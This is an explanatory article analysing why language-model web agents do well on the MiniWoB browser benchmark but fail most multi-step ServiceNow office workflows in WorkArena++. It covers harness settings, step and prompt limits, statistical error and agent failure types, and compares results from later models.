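# Why language-model web agents fail at long enterprise tasks while succeeding on short browser benchmarks

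## What a web agent does and what MiniWoB tests

A web agent is a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser. A person states a task in ordinary language, such as ordering a laptop from a company catalog, and the agent repeats a short cycle to click, type and move between pages until it finishes or reaches a limit. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose outcomes software can check. In 2024, agents built on the models GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral completed roughly two thirds of the tasks in MiniWoB, a benchmark of miniature web pages. The same kind of agent completed almost none of the multi-step office workflows on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to run internal services such as IT support.

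### The agent loop

The conference slides *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, 2024) illustrate the cycle with a page that has a text field and a Submit button. The task is to enter "Enola" into the field and press Submit. The prompt, which is the text sent to the model, contains the task, the page's HTML, a list of permitted actions and the required answer format. The model replies with two commands, fill('14', 'Enola') and click('15'), where 14 and 15 label the field and the button. Ordinary software then carries out the commands in the browser.

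Agents in the office-task experiments work in smaller steps. They write out some reasoning before each action and may issue only one action per reply, so the Enola task takes two steps. First, the model receives the goal and a page with an empty field, writes that the text must be entered first, and issues the fill command. The software executes the command and builds a new prompt from the changed page. The field now contains the name, so the model issues the click. Written reasoning improves results even on tasks this small. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's success rate on MiniWoB fell from 59.8% to 48.6% without it.

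The observation is what the model receives about the page at one step. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes the forms available in BrowserGym, the open-source software behind the 2024 ServiceNow experiments. An agent can receive the full HTML or the accessibility tree, which is a much shorter text outline of the page's elements and labels. It can also receive a screenshot, with or without numbered marks drawn over the elements. The observation also includes a list of open tabs and any error message from the last action. If an agent tries to click a button that a menu covers, the browser's error appears in the next prompt and the agent can try something else.

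Each observation covers only the current page. Drouin and colleagues note that this leaves the agent's designers to provide some form of memory. A detail from an earlier page reaches the model only if other software copies it into the prompt.

BrowserGym's usual action set has about 20 commands. Most act on a labeled element by clicking it, filling it with text, choosing an option from its menu or dragging it elsewhere. Others scroll, open or switch tabs, go to an address, send the user a message or declare the task infeasible. Some configurations add mouse movements by screen coordinates or let the model write arbitrary Python code.

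Researchers call the software around the model the harness. It builds the prompt, carries out the actions, asks the model again when a reply is in the wrong format, and enforces two limits. The first is on the length of the prompt, which must fit in the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) capped prompts at 40,000 tokens for GPT-4o, 32,000 for Mixtral and 8,000 for Llama 3. GPT-4o could accept 128,000 tokens, so its cap was the experimenters' choice. When a ServiceNow page was too long for the cap, the harness cut the accessibility tree from the end until the prompt fitted. The second limit is the step budget, the number of actions after which the harness stops a run and counts an unfinished task as a failure. *WorkArena++* set it at 50 for the office workflows to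 limit cost.

### MiniWoB

*World of Bits* (2017), by Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, introduced MiniWoB as part of a platform for web agents. They wanted agents to practice on tasks made by and for people, with a clear measure of success and the same conditions on every run. Real websites change constantly, so they stored the sites' traffic and replayed it offline. MiniWoB instead uses small artificial pages, each 160 by 210 pixels, with a short written goal.

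The following year, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) extended the collection as MiniWoB++ in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. They added tasks with longer action sequences, paraphrased instructions and layouts that vary from run to run. Agents at that time were small neural networks that learned from demonstrations and trial and error, and they already struggled with longer tasks. One network succeeded 98% of the time when told to tick up to six checkboxes, but never when told to tick five to twelve. It tended to press Submit before ticking all the boxes. A different training method raised its success rate on the longer version to 84%, so the network's design had not caused the earlier failure.

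The name MiniWoB now usually covers both collections, with 125 tasks in all. Farama's *Environments List*, part of the benchmark's documentation, gives an idea of their range:

- closing a dialog box, choosing a date or entering a password;
- finding a contact in a phone book or replying to a message in a toy inbox;
- winning a game of tic-tac-toe;
- solving a simple equation, or drawing the line that bisects an angle.

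Many of the tasks are variants of one another. Ten use the same email inbox with different instructions or difficulty settings, so an agent's skill with that inbox noticeably affects its average score.

BrowserGym's suggested budget for MiniWoB is 10 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the six models that Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues tested, averaged 3.7 steps across successful and failed runs. The budget is tight for only a few tasks. Liu and colleagues calculate that even a perfect agent needs 12 or 13 actions for the longest versions of the checkbox and social-media tasks, so an agent that takes one action per step cannot finish them in 10 steps. Drouin and colleagues allowed 15 steps. For similar reasons, EvalScope's *MiniWoB*, the manual of a current testing tool, warns against comparing scores from different step budgets.

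Although MiniWoB tasks are short, agents fail some of them partly because several require precise positions on the screen. GPT-4o's score rose from 68.2% to 72.6% when Drouin and colleagues gave it coordinates and let it use the mouse by position. The same change appeared to lower its score on ServiceNow operations, where labeled elements are nearly always enough, from 45.5% to 41.2%. An agent can therefore fail a MiniWoB task without having a weakness that matters in office work. MiniWoB also hardly tests some abilities that office work needs, so an agent can do well on it and still lack them. Boisvert and colleagues say the benchmark requires varied but minimal manipulation of the page and minimal planning.

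MiniWoB also requires little memory, because in most tasks everything the agent needs is on the current page. When Drouin and colleagues put the model's earlier reasoning back into each prompt, GPT-3.5 dropped from 41.3% to 36.2%, and they observed that agents with this feature tended to stick to early decisions, including wrong ones. GPT-4o lost 1.5 points, which is within the noise. Llama 3 did better with its earlier reasoning, so including it doesn't always hurt performance.

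*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) still treats MiniWoB as a test of "atomic skills" such as clicking, typing and selecting.

### Work on an enterprise platform

ServiceNow's pages look quite different from MiniWoB's. The company's research group built the WorkArena benchmarks on free developer copies of the product, which had more than 7,000 corporate customers in 2023. Users mostly work with a few types of page. Lists are tables of records, such as reported incidents or pieces of hardware, that users can filter. Forms create or change a single record. Dashboards chart the state of work or stock, the service catalog is an internal shop for equipment, and the knowledge base holds company rules and instructions. Employees use tickets to assign work to each other.

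Even a single operation on such a page can take many actions. Drouin and colleagues wrote scripts to solve each of their basic tasks, and these needed 13 to 20 browser actions on average to filter a list and 47 to enter a new hardware asset. Human-written scripts are not always the shortest solution, but these counts are far higher than MiniWoB's 3.7 steps. The pages also change as the user works. For example, setting an incident to "Resolved" makes the resolution notes field mandatory, and some forms keep required fields behind a tab that the user has to open.

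A workflow crosses many pages because the platform stores different kinds of records in different places. Boisvert and colleagues give the example of restocking. An IT worker reads the assignment in a ticket, checks a dashboard to find which items are low, orders the missing quantities in the service catalog, and returns to close the ticket. The dashboard numbers are no longer in view when the worker fills in the order form. Onboarding a new employee also crosses several pages, and its steps follow a fixed order. The worker creates a user account, orders a laptop, and then assigns the laptop to that user, which is only possible once the account exists.

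### Validators and standard errors

A validator is a function that checks whether the agent has completed the task. BrowserGym runs it after every action. MiniWoB's validators are scripts inside the page. The ServiceNow validators query the platform's database, inspect the open page, or compare the agent's chat message with a list of acceptable answers. For an order, the validator looks up the request in the database and checks the item, quantity and specifications.

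The success rate is the share of runs that complete the whole task, with no credit for partial completion. One ServiceNow task asks for six laptops with particular software. A run that orders only one laptop scores zero, as does a run that never finds the catalog. This rule is strict but easy to apply consistently. It is less reliable for free-text answers, because a correct answer counts as wrong if its form is not on the list of accepted answers.

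A success rate from a limited number of runs is an estimate, and the standard error measures its precision. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues compute it as σ/√N, where N is the number of runs and σ is the spread of the individual results. When each run either succeeds or fails, σ equals √(p(1 − p)) for a success rate p. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 69.8% of 625 MiniWoB runs, which gives a standard error of √(0.698 × 0.302)/√625, or 1.8 percentage points. The plausible range for the true rate is commonly taken as two standard errors on either side, here about 66% to 73%. The model o1 Mini scored 67.8% with a standard error of 1.9 points. The two-point difference between the models is smaller than its standard error of about 2.6 points, so these results do not establish which model is better.

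The formula has two weaknesses. First, it treats all runs as independent, but the 625 runs are 125 tasks with five random variations each. If an agent always passed or always failed all five variations of a task together, there would in effect be only 125 results, and the standard error would be 4.1 points instead of 1.8. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to analyze evaluation results that are related in this way. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such analysis, cites Miller's finding that the corrected error can be more than three times the usual one. Second, the formula is unreliable when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. An agent that fails all of 235 runs gets a standard error of zero, although an agent with a true success rate of 1.3% would fail them all about one time in twenty. These weaknesses are reasons to be careful about differences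 of a few points between models or harness settings, but neither could explain a sixty-point gap between two benchmarks.

### Candidate explanations

Researchers have attributed failures on long tasks to memory, context limits and planning, often without separating them. They can test each explanation by checking what the prompt contained when the agent failed.

Memory is the agent's ability to keep and use information from earlier steps, whether the harness keeps it in the prompt or in a separate store. The clearest memory failure occurs when the agent needs a fact it saw on an earlier page, but the fact is missing from the current prompt. If the agent succeeds after an experimenter restores the fact, the failure was due to memory.

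In a context failure, the model does not use a fact that is in its prompt, perhaps because the fact sits among tens of thousands of tokens of page text. Repeating the fact may change little, but shortening the rest of the prompt should help. Context limits also include cases where the harness cuts off part of an oversized page. The fact is then missing from the prompt because the current page is too long, and a larger window or a more compact observation would restore it.

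Planning means choosing and ordering the subtasks that lead to the goal, and revising them when something changes. When planning fails, the agent has the facts it needs but doesn't correctly work out what to do next. The direct way to test for this is to give the agent the list of subtasks and see whether it then completes the task.

Benchmark categories do not always match these distinctions. Boisvert and colleagues class onboarding as a memorization task. In one version, however, the agent's instructions contain all the employee's details and the harness repeats them at every step, so the agent has to pick the right detail from its prompt but does not have to remember it.

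Three further explanations do not depend on any of these abilities. A longer task gives the agent more chances to make an ordinary mistake, even if it is equally reliable at every step. The platform may have hidden state, meaning facts that matter to the task but do not appear on the page or in the reply to an action. The test setup may also cause failures, for example if the step budget is too small or the harness discards useful information.

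A single failure can involve several of these at once. In the laptop task, GPT-4o tried to set the quantity to six by clicking a menu entry instead of using the command for selecting an option. The action failed and the quantity stayed at one. The next prompt contained the model's earlier reasoning, and GPT-4o continued as if the change had worked, writing that the quantity "has been set to 6". The failure began as a step error. It became a context failure if the prompt included the page outline showing the old quantity and the model overlooked it. The harness also contributed by carrying the mistaken reasoning forward, and repeating the run without that history would show how much it mattered.

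## WorkArena++ in 2024: about 70% on MiniWoB, near zero on office workflows

In 2024, Boisvert and colleagues tested five agents on multi-step ServiceNow workflows and compared the results with the agents' MiniWoB scores. The best agent completed nine of its 470 workflow runs. People completed 92 of 98 runs on the same kind of task.

### From single operations to workflows

The workflows are chains of simpler tasks, most of which come from the original WorkArena benchmark. Drouin and colleagues designed its 33 tasks as single operations on ServiceNow pages. In twelve, the agent filters or sorts a list; in nine, it orders an item from the catalog; in five, it fills in a form; and in four, it reads values from charts. The other three are searching the knowledge base, opening a page through the main menu and logging in as another user. The instructions for these tasks, called level 1 (L1), contain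 every value the agent needs.

Boisvert and colleagues combined such operations, along with a few new ones such as changing an existing record, into 341 workflows. They could confirm that the workflows were possible by running the L1 solution scripts in sequence. For onboarding, validators check the new account, the laptop order and the laptop's assignment one by one, while for other workflows a single database query checks the final result. Every run uses a fresh user account, so one agent's changes to a list's layout do not affect the next run.

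Each workflow has two versions, for a total of 682 tasks. In the L2 version, the user's message lists the steps. In the L3 version, the agent receives a ticket, as an employee would, and can look up the procedure in the company's knowledge base.

WorkArena++ sorts its workflows into five categories by the skill each is meant to test. It samples 235 test runs per level, spread more evenly across the categories than the workflows are.

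| Category | Workflows | Test runs per level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and problem solving | 66 | 44 | Schedule changes to IT systems so that they do not overlap |
| Information retrieval | 39 | 56 | Find the item lowest in stock on a chart and reorder it |
| Data-driven decision making and reasoning | 156 | 55 | Choose the investments with the highest total return within a budget |
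| Sophisticated memorization | 28 | 48 | Open a certain page and create a record with given values |
| Contextual understanding | 52 | 32 | Recognize that a requested form field does not exist |

Some of these tasks require reasoning even when the agent knows the procedure. In the scheduling workflows, high-risk changes last three days, moderate-risk changes two and low-risk changes one. Higher-impact changes must come first, and the gap between consecutive changes normally may not exceed a day.

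In 26 of the 28 workflows in the memorization category, the agent only has to open a page and perform one operation there. The other two are onboarding a new employee and offboarding a departing one.

### The duplicate-expenses task in both versions

In one workflow, the agent must remove duplicate entries from a list of company expenses. In the L2 version, it receives a message with three steps: open the "Expense Lines" page, filter the list for entries whose description contains the tag #SERIES-0cbf9a92-4, and delete the duplicates so that one remains. The message doesn't explain how to find the page in the menu or set up the filter. The harness repeats the message in every prompt, so the agent can always see the steps and the tag.

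In the L3 version, the message is only "Please complete the following task." The browser opens on a ticket that gives the details and refers to a knowledge base article about managing expenses. According to the article, the agent should keep duplicate expenses that are linked to a task, such as a change request, and delete the others. If all or none of them are linked, it should keep the oldest. If the dates are the same, it should keep the most expensive, and if the costs are the same too, it may keep any one of them. The agent then has to return to the ticket, set its state to "Closed - Complete" and press Update to save the change.

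The L3 version is harder in three ways. The agent has to work out the steps, which tests planning. It has to use the tag and the rules after leaving the pages that contain them, which tests memory. Reading the article and closing the ticket also take extra actions, but the step budget is still 50. When an agent completes a workflow at L2 but not at L3, it is unclear from the scores alone which of these differences was responsible.

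### The scores

These are the success rates in percent. Each model had 625 runs on MiniWoB, 330 on L1 and 235 on each of the other levels.

| Tasks | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with screenshots | Llama 3 | Mixtral | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | 43.4 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 62.4 | 93.5 |
| L1: single operations | 6.1 | 42.7 | 41.8 | 17.9 | 12.4 | not tested |
| L2: workflows with steps | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.9 |
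| L3: workflows from a ticket | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.9 |

People did about equally well on MiniWoB and on the workflows, but every agent's score fell to near zero. The two open models, Llama 3 and Mixtral, had most of their drop between MiniWoB and L1, where the agent performs one operation on a ServiceNow page. Each lost about 50 points there. GPT-4o lost 29 points at that step and another 40 between L1 and L2, where the workflows begin. An agent that fails most single operations will complete few chains of them, even if chaining adds no difficulty.

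GPT-4o's 3.0% score at L2 comes from seven completed runs, all in the memorization category. These runs don't show that GPT-4o had a good memory, because the harness repeated the instructions at every step and most memorization workflows require only one operation once the right page is open. The category also makes up 20% of the test runs but only 8% of the workflows. If categories were weighted by their number of workflows, GPT-4o's L2 score would be about 1.2%.

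With screenshots, GPT-4o also completed two information-retrieval runs in which it had to read values from charts. Boisvert and colleagues take this as a sign that vision can help, but two runs are weak evidence, and the agent could read many charts without screenshots too. In Drouin and colleagues' tests, the agent completed 62.5% of the L1 chart tasks without screenshots and 72.5% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

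Boisvert and colleagues took their MiniWoB scores from Drouin and colleagues' earlier paper, *WorkArena*, but the figures in that paper are four to six points lower: 38.9% for GPT-3.5, 66.1% for GPT-4o, 67.7% for GPT-4o with screenshots and 62.6% for Llama 3. *WorkArena* has no result for Mixtral. The two papers' L1 scores match for the other models. Even with the lower MiniWoB figure, GPT-4o scores 63 points lower on L2 than on MiniWoB.

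The agents' settings also differed between experiments. GPT-4o had 15 steps and no record of its past reasoning in the earlier experiments, but 50 steps and a full record for the workflows. When Drouin and colleagues added the record at L1, GPT-4o's score went from 45.5% to 42.4%, which could be chance. The change in settings is therefore unlikely to explain much of the drop on the workflows.

At the usual 95% confidence level, an agent with no successes in 235 runs could still have a true success rate p of up to about 1.3%. At that rate, the chance of failing every run, (1 − p)^235, is 5%. The limit rises to 6.6% for an agent with no successes in the 44 planning runs, and to 8.9% for one with none in the 32 infeasible tasks. Many runs are variations of the same task, so they are not fully independent, and the real limits are probably somewhat higher.

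GPT-4o succeeded seven times at L2 and never at L3, and the difference is probably not due to chance. If the levels were equally hard and the runs independent, all seven successes would occur at L2 less than 1% of the time. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral failed every run at both levels, so their scores are no evidence that L3 was harder for them.

### The human baseline

Boisvert and colleagues recruited 15 volunteers to check that the tasks were solvable. The participants watched a 15-minute talk about ServiceNow's page types and the test software, then explored the platform for another 15 minutes. Each attempted up to seven tasks in the same browser interface that the agents used. Together they attempted 49 task instances at L2, where the instructions list the steps, and 49 at L3, where the task comes as a ticket. They completed 46 at each level.

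GPT-4o attempted the same 98 instances. The text of WorkArena++ gives its overall success rate as 2.1%, but the paper's table lists 2.1% for L2 alone and 0% for L3. The L2 figure corresponds to one successful run, so the overall rate is about 1%.

The participants were not typical office workers, since 11 of the 15 had worked for ServiceNow and all had university degrees. But seven said they had never used the product, and some of the employees were student researchers whose work did not involve it. Boisvert and colleagues also note that the language models had already learned a lot about ServiceNow, probably from public documentation and support forums. This makes it less plausible that the participants outperformed the models because they were familiar with the product.

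Test conditions favored the human participants in some respects. They had no limit on the number of actions, and a panel showed them whether the task was complete. The panel was useful at L3, where most of them set the ticket to closed but forgot to save it. The organizers then told everyone to press Update, and the mistake stopped. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this hint cannot explain the gap, because the agents failed in the first steps of L3 tasks, before the hint would have helped. That is convincing for a gap of more than 90 points, but the 93.9% figure does not measure how people would do with a limit of 50 actions and no sign of whether they had finished.

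### How the agents failed

WorkArena++ describes several types of error from runs by GPT-4o and Llama 3. It gives examples but no counts, so it is unclear how many failures each type caused.

Some errors involved information that was on the page. In one run, the agent had to sort a list of change requests by number and then by a second column. The list was already sorted by number, and the column header was labeled as sorted. The agent mentioned the label in its reasoning but kept clicking the header to sort the list. This is a context failure, since the agent had the fact in its prompt and did not use it. In another run, it made an ordinary step error by trying to click element 252 instead of a252, leaving out the letter for the part of the page that contained the link.

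Agents also failed to look for things that were out of view. ServiceNow's main menu has folded sections, and the links inside them are missing from the accessibility tree until someone opens the section. One agent had filled in all but one field of a change request, and the last field, "Close notes", was behind a tab. Instead of opening the tab, the agent wrote the text into another field and erased what was there. This is better described as a small planning failure than as a problem of hidden state, because a single click would have revealed the field and the agent did not add that step to its plan.

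The researchers group another set of errors as hallucinations. The models sometimes called functions that the harness did not offer, such as "check" and "uncheck". These functions exist in Playwright, a browser automation library, and the models may have learned them in training. The researchers also report that models tried to click imaginary buttons, but the "All" menu in their printed example does exist. The agent identified it by its text, in Playwright's notation, instead of by its number. These are step errors, and the test setup contributed to some of them, since a harness that accepted Playwright commands could have carried out that click.

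Imagined progress was a more serious problem because it turned one mistake into a failed run. After erasing the wrong field in the change request, the agent wrote that it only had to submit the form, then did so, which ended the run. In a similar case, an agent entered a computer's correct serial number, then typed the cost center "IT" over it. It later found the tab with the cost center field but still wrote that the serial number was correct. These are context failures if the prompt still showed the wrong value. As in the laptop order, the record of past reasoning may have carried the mistake forward.

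Agents also repeated actions that had no effect. One agent, looking for the hardware section of the catalog, planned to click on the search box and then type in it. The click produced no error message and no change that the agent could see, and the agent repeated it until the run ended. Its past actions were in the prompt, so it could have noticed the repetition, but it did not revise its plan. This matches Drouin and colleagues' observation that agents with a record of their reasoning tended to stick to early decisions.

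At L3, some agents misunderstood the assignment. One opened a ticket that described a hardware record to be created, mistook the ticket for an existing record, concluded that the work was done, and set the ticket to "Closed Complete". In another run, the agent tried to edit locked values in the ticket. Errors this early in a run cannot come from a long history or an accumulation of small mistakes. They could be planning failures in a broad sense, but the one-sentence instruction may also have given these models too little information. Explaining in the prompt what tickets are would have been an easy way to test this.

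### Does the experiment show that agents cannot plan?

Boisvert and colleagues attribute most of the failures to mistakes in planning and reasoning rather than trouble with basic operations, but their results only partly support this.

The L2 tasks give the agent a list of steps, which removes much of the planning. Three of the four models still failed every run, and GPT-4o failed 97% of its runs. The lack of a step list therefore cannot be the main reason for the low scores. Smaller-scale planning could still be a problem, because the agent has to work out how to carry out each step and, in some tasks, draw up a schedule or choose investments. But GPT-4o also failed 41 of the 48 memorization runs, where the instructions were clear and there was little to decide.

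Trouble with single operations is at least as plausible an explanation. In Drouin and colleagues' tests, no model completed any L1 task that involved filtering a list. The second step of the expenses workflow requires the agent to filter a list, and many other workflows also start from a list of records with a certain tag. An agent that cannot set up the filter may fail before it has to decide anything about duplicates.

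Drouin and colleagues attribute the L1 agents' poor filtering results to the unusual design of the filter menu, but the step limit may have contributed. The agents had 15 steps, while the researchers' own scripts averaged more than 15 actions on five of the six filtering tasks. L2 agents had a better chance of applying the filter in the expenses task, because it has only one condition and they had 50 steps.

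The 50-step limit may still have been too low for some workflows, possibly including onboarding. Boisvert and colleagues calculated from their scripts that it was enough for most of the test tasks, which implies that some needed more. At L1, the scripts averaged 18 actions to create a user, 4 to order the laptop and 47 to enter a hardware asset, or 69 in total. The onboarding forms may be shorter, and a skilled agent can sometimes use fewer actions than a script. But the agents could perform only one action per step, and failed clicks counted toward the limit.

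The prompt limit was 8,000 tokens for Llama 3, 15,000 for GPT-3.5 and 40,000 for GPT-4o. To stay within it, the harness shortened the page but not the record of past reasoning, so the agent saw less of a long page as the run went on. The printed examples of reasoning are mostly 30 to 100 words long. If each step added about 80 tokens, the record would take up 3,200 tokens after 40 steps, or 40% of Llama 3's prompt. The instructions and the list of actions also took up space, so the harness could easily have cut a button or table row that Llama 3 needed.

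A separate test suggests that prompt length mattered little for single operations. Boisvert and colleagues gave a Llama 3 agent four prompt limits at L1 and measured success rates of 18.2% with 13,000 tokens, 17.6% with 32,000, 14.8% with 64,000 and 17.9% with 130,000. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. But even the smallest limit exceeded the 8,000 tokens that Llama 3 had for the workflows, and the researchers warn that more complex tasks will probably need longer prompts.

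The agents' only memory was the record of their past reasoning and actions, which Boisvert and colleagues call crude. It did not include the pages they had seen. In the L3 expenses task, an agent that read the ticket without writing down the tag would no longer have it when it reached the expense list, and going back to the ticket would take more steps. A person could copy the tag or keep the ticket open in another tab, but the agents had no commands for opening or switching tabs.

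Because of these limits, the zeros differ in how much they reveal about planning:

- Llama 3's zeros at L2 and L3 are the hardest to interpret, because the short prompt could have hidden necessary parts of the page. The model also failed 82% of single operations.
- GPT-3.5 failed 94% of single operations, so its failure on workflows was to be expected whether or not it could plan.
- Mixtral had more room in its prompt, but it failed 88% of single operations.
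- GPT-4o's zero at L3 could reflect planning, memory, the extra actions or confusion about the ticket.

The zeros on infeasible tasks raise a different problem. When an agent can't find a form field, it has to determine whether the field does not exist, is behind a tab, or was in the part of the page that the harness removed. Where the harness had cut the page, the prompt alone did not contain enough information to determine this.

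GPT-4o's results at L2 are the most informative. It had the largest prompt, received the steps in every message and did fairly well on single operations, yet it completed none of the 44 planning runs and none of the 55 data-driven ones. It is reasonable to suspect that weak planning and reasoning caused these failures. To confirm this, the researchers would have needed to show that GPT-4o could carry out the same operations when someone else made the decisions. Boisvert's conference slides list both long-term planning and the huge size of observations among the unsolved problems.

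Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues repeated the tests with newer models in December 2024, but some zeros in the L3 column of their results table stand for tests they skipped to save money.

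## The same office tasks with later models, December 2024 to 2026

Later models did much better on the L2 workflows, where the agent receives a list of steps. GPT-4o completed 3.0% of these runs in mid-2024. In nearly the same harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 39.1% in December 2024 and GPT-5 completed 69.4% in August 2025. MiniWoB scores barely changed over the same period. The L3 versions of the workflows, which give the agent only a ticket, remained difficult.

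### The December 2024 rerun

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues tested six models in an agent called GenericAgent. They kept the configuration from WorkArena++ and describe one addition, a setting that puts all of the agent's earlier reasoning into each prompt. Boisvert and colleagues describe their own agents as already having such a record, so this may have changed little. More clearly, the rerun's example prompt lists commands for opening and switching tabs, which the earlier agents lacked, so an agent could now keep one page open while it worked on another. GenericAgent received accessibility trees without screenshots, and its optional modules for writing a plan and criticizing a draft action were off.

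Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 39.1% of the 235 L2 runs (standard error 3.2 points), followed by o1 Mini with 14.9%, GPT-4o with 8.5% and Llama 3.1 405B with 7.2%. The two smallest models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o Mini, completed about 2% and 1%.

This GPT-4o was a newer version, from August 2024. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues compare its 8.5% with an earlier 3.8%, which came from an agent that also had screenshots. The earlier text-only agent scored 3.0%, so the like-for-like change is from seven completed runs to 20. This difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-4o's MiniWoB score, 63.8%, was lower than both earlier scores, 66.1% and 71.3%, perhaps partly because the rerun allowed 10 steps and Drouin and colleagues had allowed 15.

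Claude and o1 Mini scored almost the same on the single operations of L1, with 56.4% and 56.7%, but Claude led by 24 points on L2. Average reliability at single operations therefore does not explain Claude's lead. However, o1 Mini may have been worse at particular operations that many workflows require, such as filtering lists.

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues also compare Claude and GPT-4o on the six-laptop order that GPT-4o got wrong. One of Claude's actions failed too. It clicked the checkbox for Adobe Acrobat, and the browser returned an error because the checkbox's label was in the way. Claude found the label in the accessibility tree, clicked that instead and completed the order. The researchers take this as a sign that Claude can recover from its errors, but it is only one task, and Claude's error message showed what was blocking the click.

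### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Researchers can submit an agent's scores to BrowserGym's public leaderboard. In one submission, *new-results*, the user jaiswala reported August 2025 scores for six newer models on MiniWoB and L2. All six ran in GenericAgent without screenshots, with the memory and planning modules off and a prompt limit of 40,000 tokens, the same limit GPT-4o had in 2024.

In April 2026, Lù and Reddy added scores for Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen models in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*. They also used GenericAgent, but with different settings. The table combines the three sets of results, in percent, ordered by MiniWoB score.

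| Model | Test date | MiniWoB | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 77.1 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | April 2026 | 74.7 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | April 2026 | 74.1 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 71.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | April 2026 | 70.9 | 18.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | August 2025 | 70.7 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | December 2024 | 69.8 | 39.1 |
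| Qwen3.5-9B, after extra training | April 2026 | 69.0 | 9.7 |
| o1 Mini | December 2024 | 67.8 | 14.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 66.4 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 64.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | December 2024 | 64.6 | 7.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 64.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | December 2024 | 63.8 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | April 2026 | 63.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | April 2026 | 61.1 | 1.6 |
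| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2024 | 57.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | December 2024 | 56.6 | 1.3 |

GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet score within one point of each other on MiniWoB, well within the margin of error, but range from 40.4% to 69.4% on L2. Across all six models from August 2025, scores span 7.5 points on MiniWoB and 67 points on L2.

Within each set of tests, MiniWoB and L2 rank the models in almost the same order. Every model below 66% on MiniWoB completed less than 9% of L2, so a low MiniWoB score fairly reliably predicts poor results on L2 workflows. A higher score predicts little about how well an agent will do on them, because models at 69% or above completed anywhere from 9.7% to 69.4%.

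### Limits on the comparison

Comparisons between models tested on the same date are the safest. Lù and Reddy write that they used the same harness and observation format as the December 2024 rerun, but their multimodal models also received a screenshot at every step. They allowed 65,536 tokens in total, with up to 57,344 for the prompt, and 15 steps on MiniWoB instead of 10. These changes could have raised the Gemini and Qwen scores.

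The L2 tasks differed as well. Lù and Reddy used 185 tasks from a newer version of WorkArena, and only 147 of these had a match in the rerun. When they recalculated the older models' scores on those 147, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 38.8% and GPT-4o had 7.5%. Both scores were close to those on the full set, so using only the matching tasks probably made little difference.

The dashboard tasks are a bigger problem, because Lù and Reddy report that all eleven models scored zero on all 57 of them. This includes Gemini 3 Pro, which completed 82.5% of the chart-reading tasks at L1. They found that four L2 tasks were impossible because the catalog lacked the required item. A uniform zero suggests that a fault in the setup affected more tasks than these four, but Lù and Reddy do not identify one. The zero may also be inexact, since Gemini 3 Pro's category scores add up to about 73 completed tasks, while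 its overall score implies 77.

If Gemini 3 Pro had done as well on the dashboard tasks as on the other 128, its L2 score would have been about 60% instead of 41.6%. So the table is not enough to conclude that GPT-5 is 28 points better at these workflows.

### Why MiniWoB scores stall near 75%

Lù and Reddy divide MiniWoB's 625 runs into seven types. Gemini 3.1 Pro, their best model on this benchmark, failed 143 runs, more than half of them in two types. It failed 46 of the 55 runs that involve dragging and 32 of the 91 they class as reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro performed almost the same on these types, succeeding in 16.4% of the dragging runs and 63.5% of the reasoning runs.

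The harness is a likely cause of the dragging failures. Lù and Reddy list actions such as clicking, typing and choosing from menus, but not dragging or moving the mouse to a position. The August 2025 agents also acted on labeled elements and received no coordinates. Without the dragging runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score would be 83%.

The reasoning failures are harder to explain. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's 64.8% on these runs, although it trailed by 38 points on L2. If the remaining tasks were too hard for weaker models to work out, Gemini should have scored higher. Many of the failures more likely have a shared cause, such as the agents' limited set of actions, but Lù and Reddy did not test this. Humans score high on MiniWoB, so most of its tasks are possible.

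Strong models have little room to improve on the MiniWoB tasks that most resemble office work. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 84 of the 85 runs in the workflow category. The benchmark combines tasks that nearly every capable model can do with tasks that the harness may prevent any of them from doing, so getting better at long workflows would barely change the average score.

### Training on a stronger model's runs

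Lù and Reddy also tested whether a small model could learn from a stronger one. Gemini 3 Pro explored six websites from WebArena, a benchmark of working copies of sites such as a shop and a discussion forum. It then wrote 3,000 tasks, along with notes on what a successful result would look like. In a fresh session, Gemini attempted each task without the notes. Gemini then used the notes to judge the runs and accepted 2,322 as successful. Lù and Reddy trained Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce the reasoning and actions in those runs.

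The model improved on ServiceNow even though none of the training runs took place there. Its L1 score rose from 33.3% to 51.5%, and its L2 score from 2.2% to 9.7%, or from four completed tasks to 18. One L2 task was to find the expiration date of a warranty. The original model kept returning to the home page and failed after 35 actions. The trained model found the right list, filtered it by user and reported the date in 19 actions.

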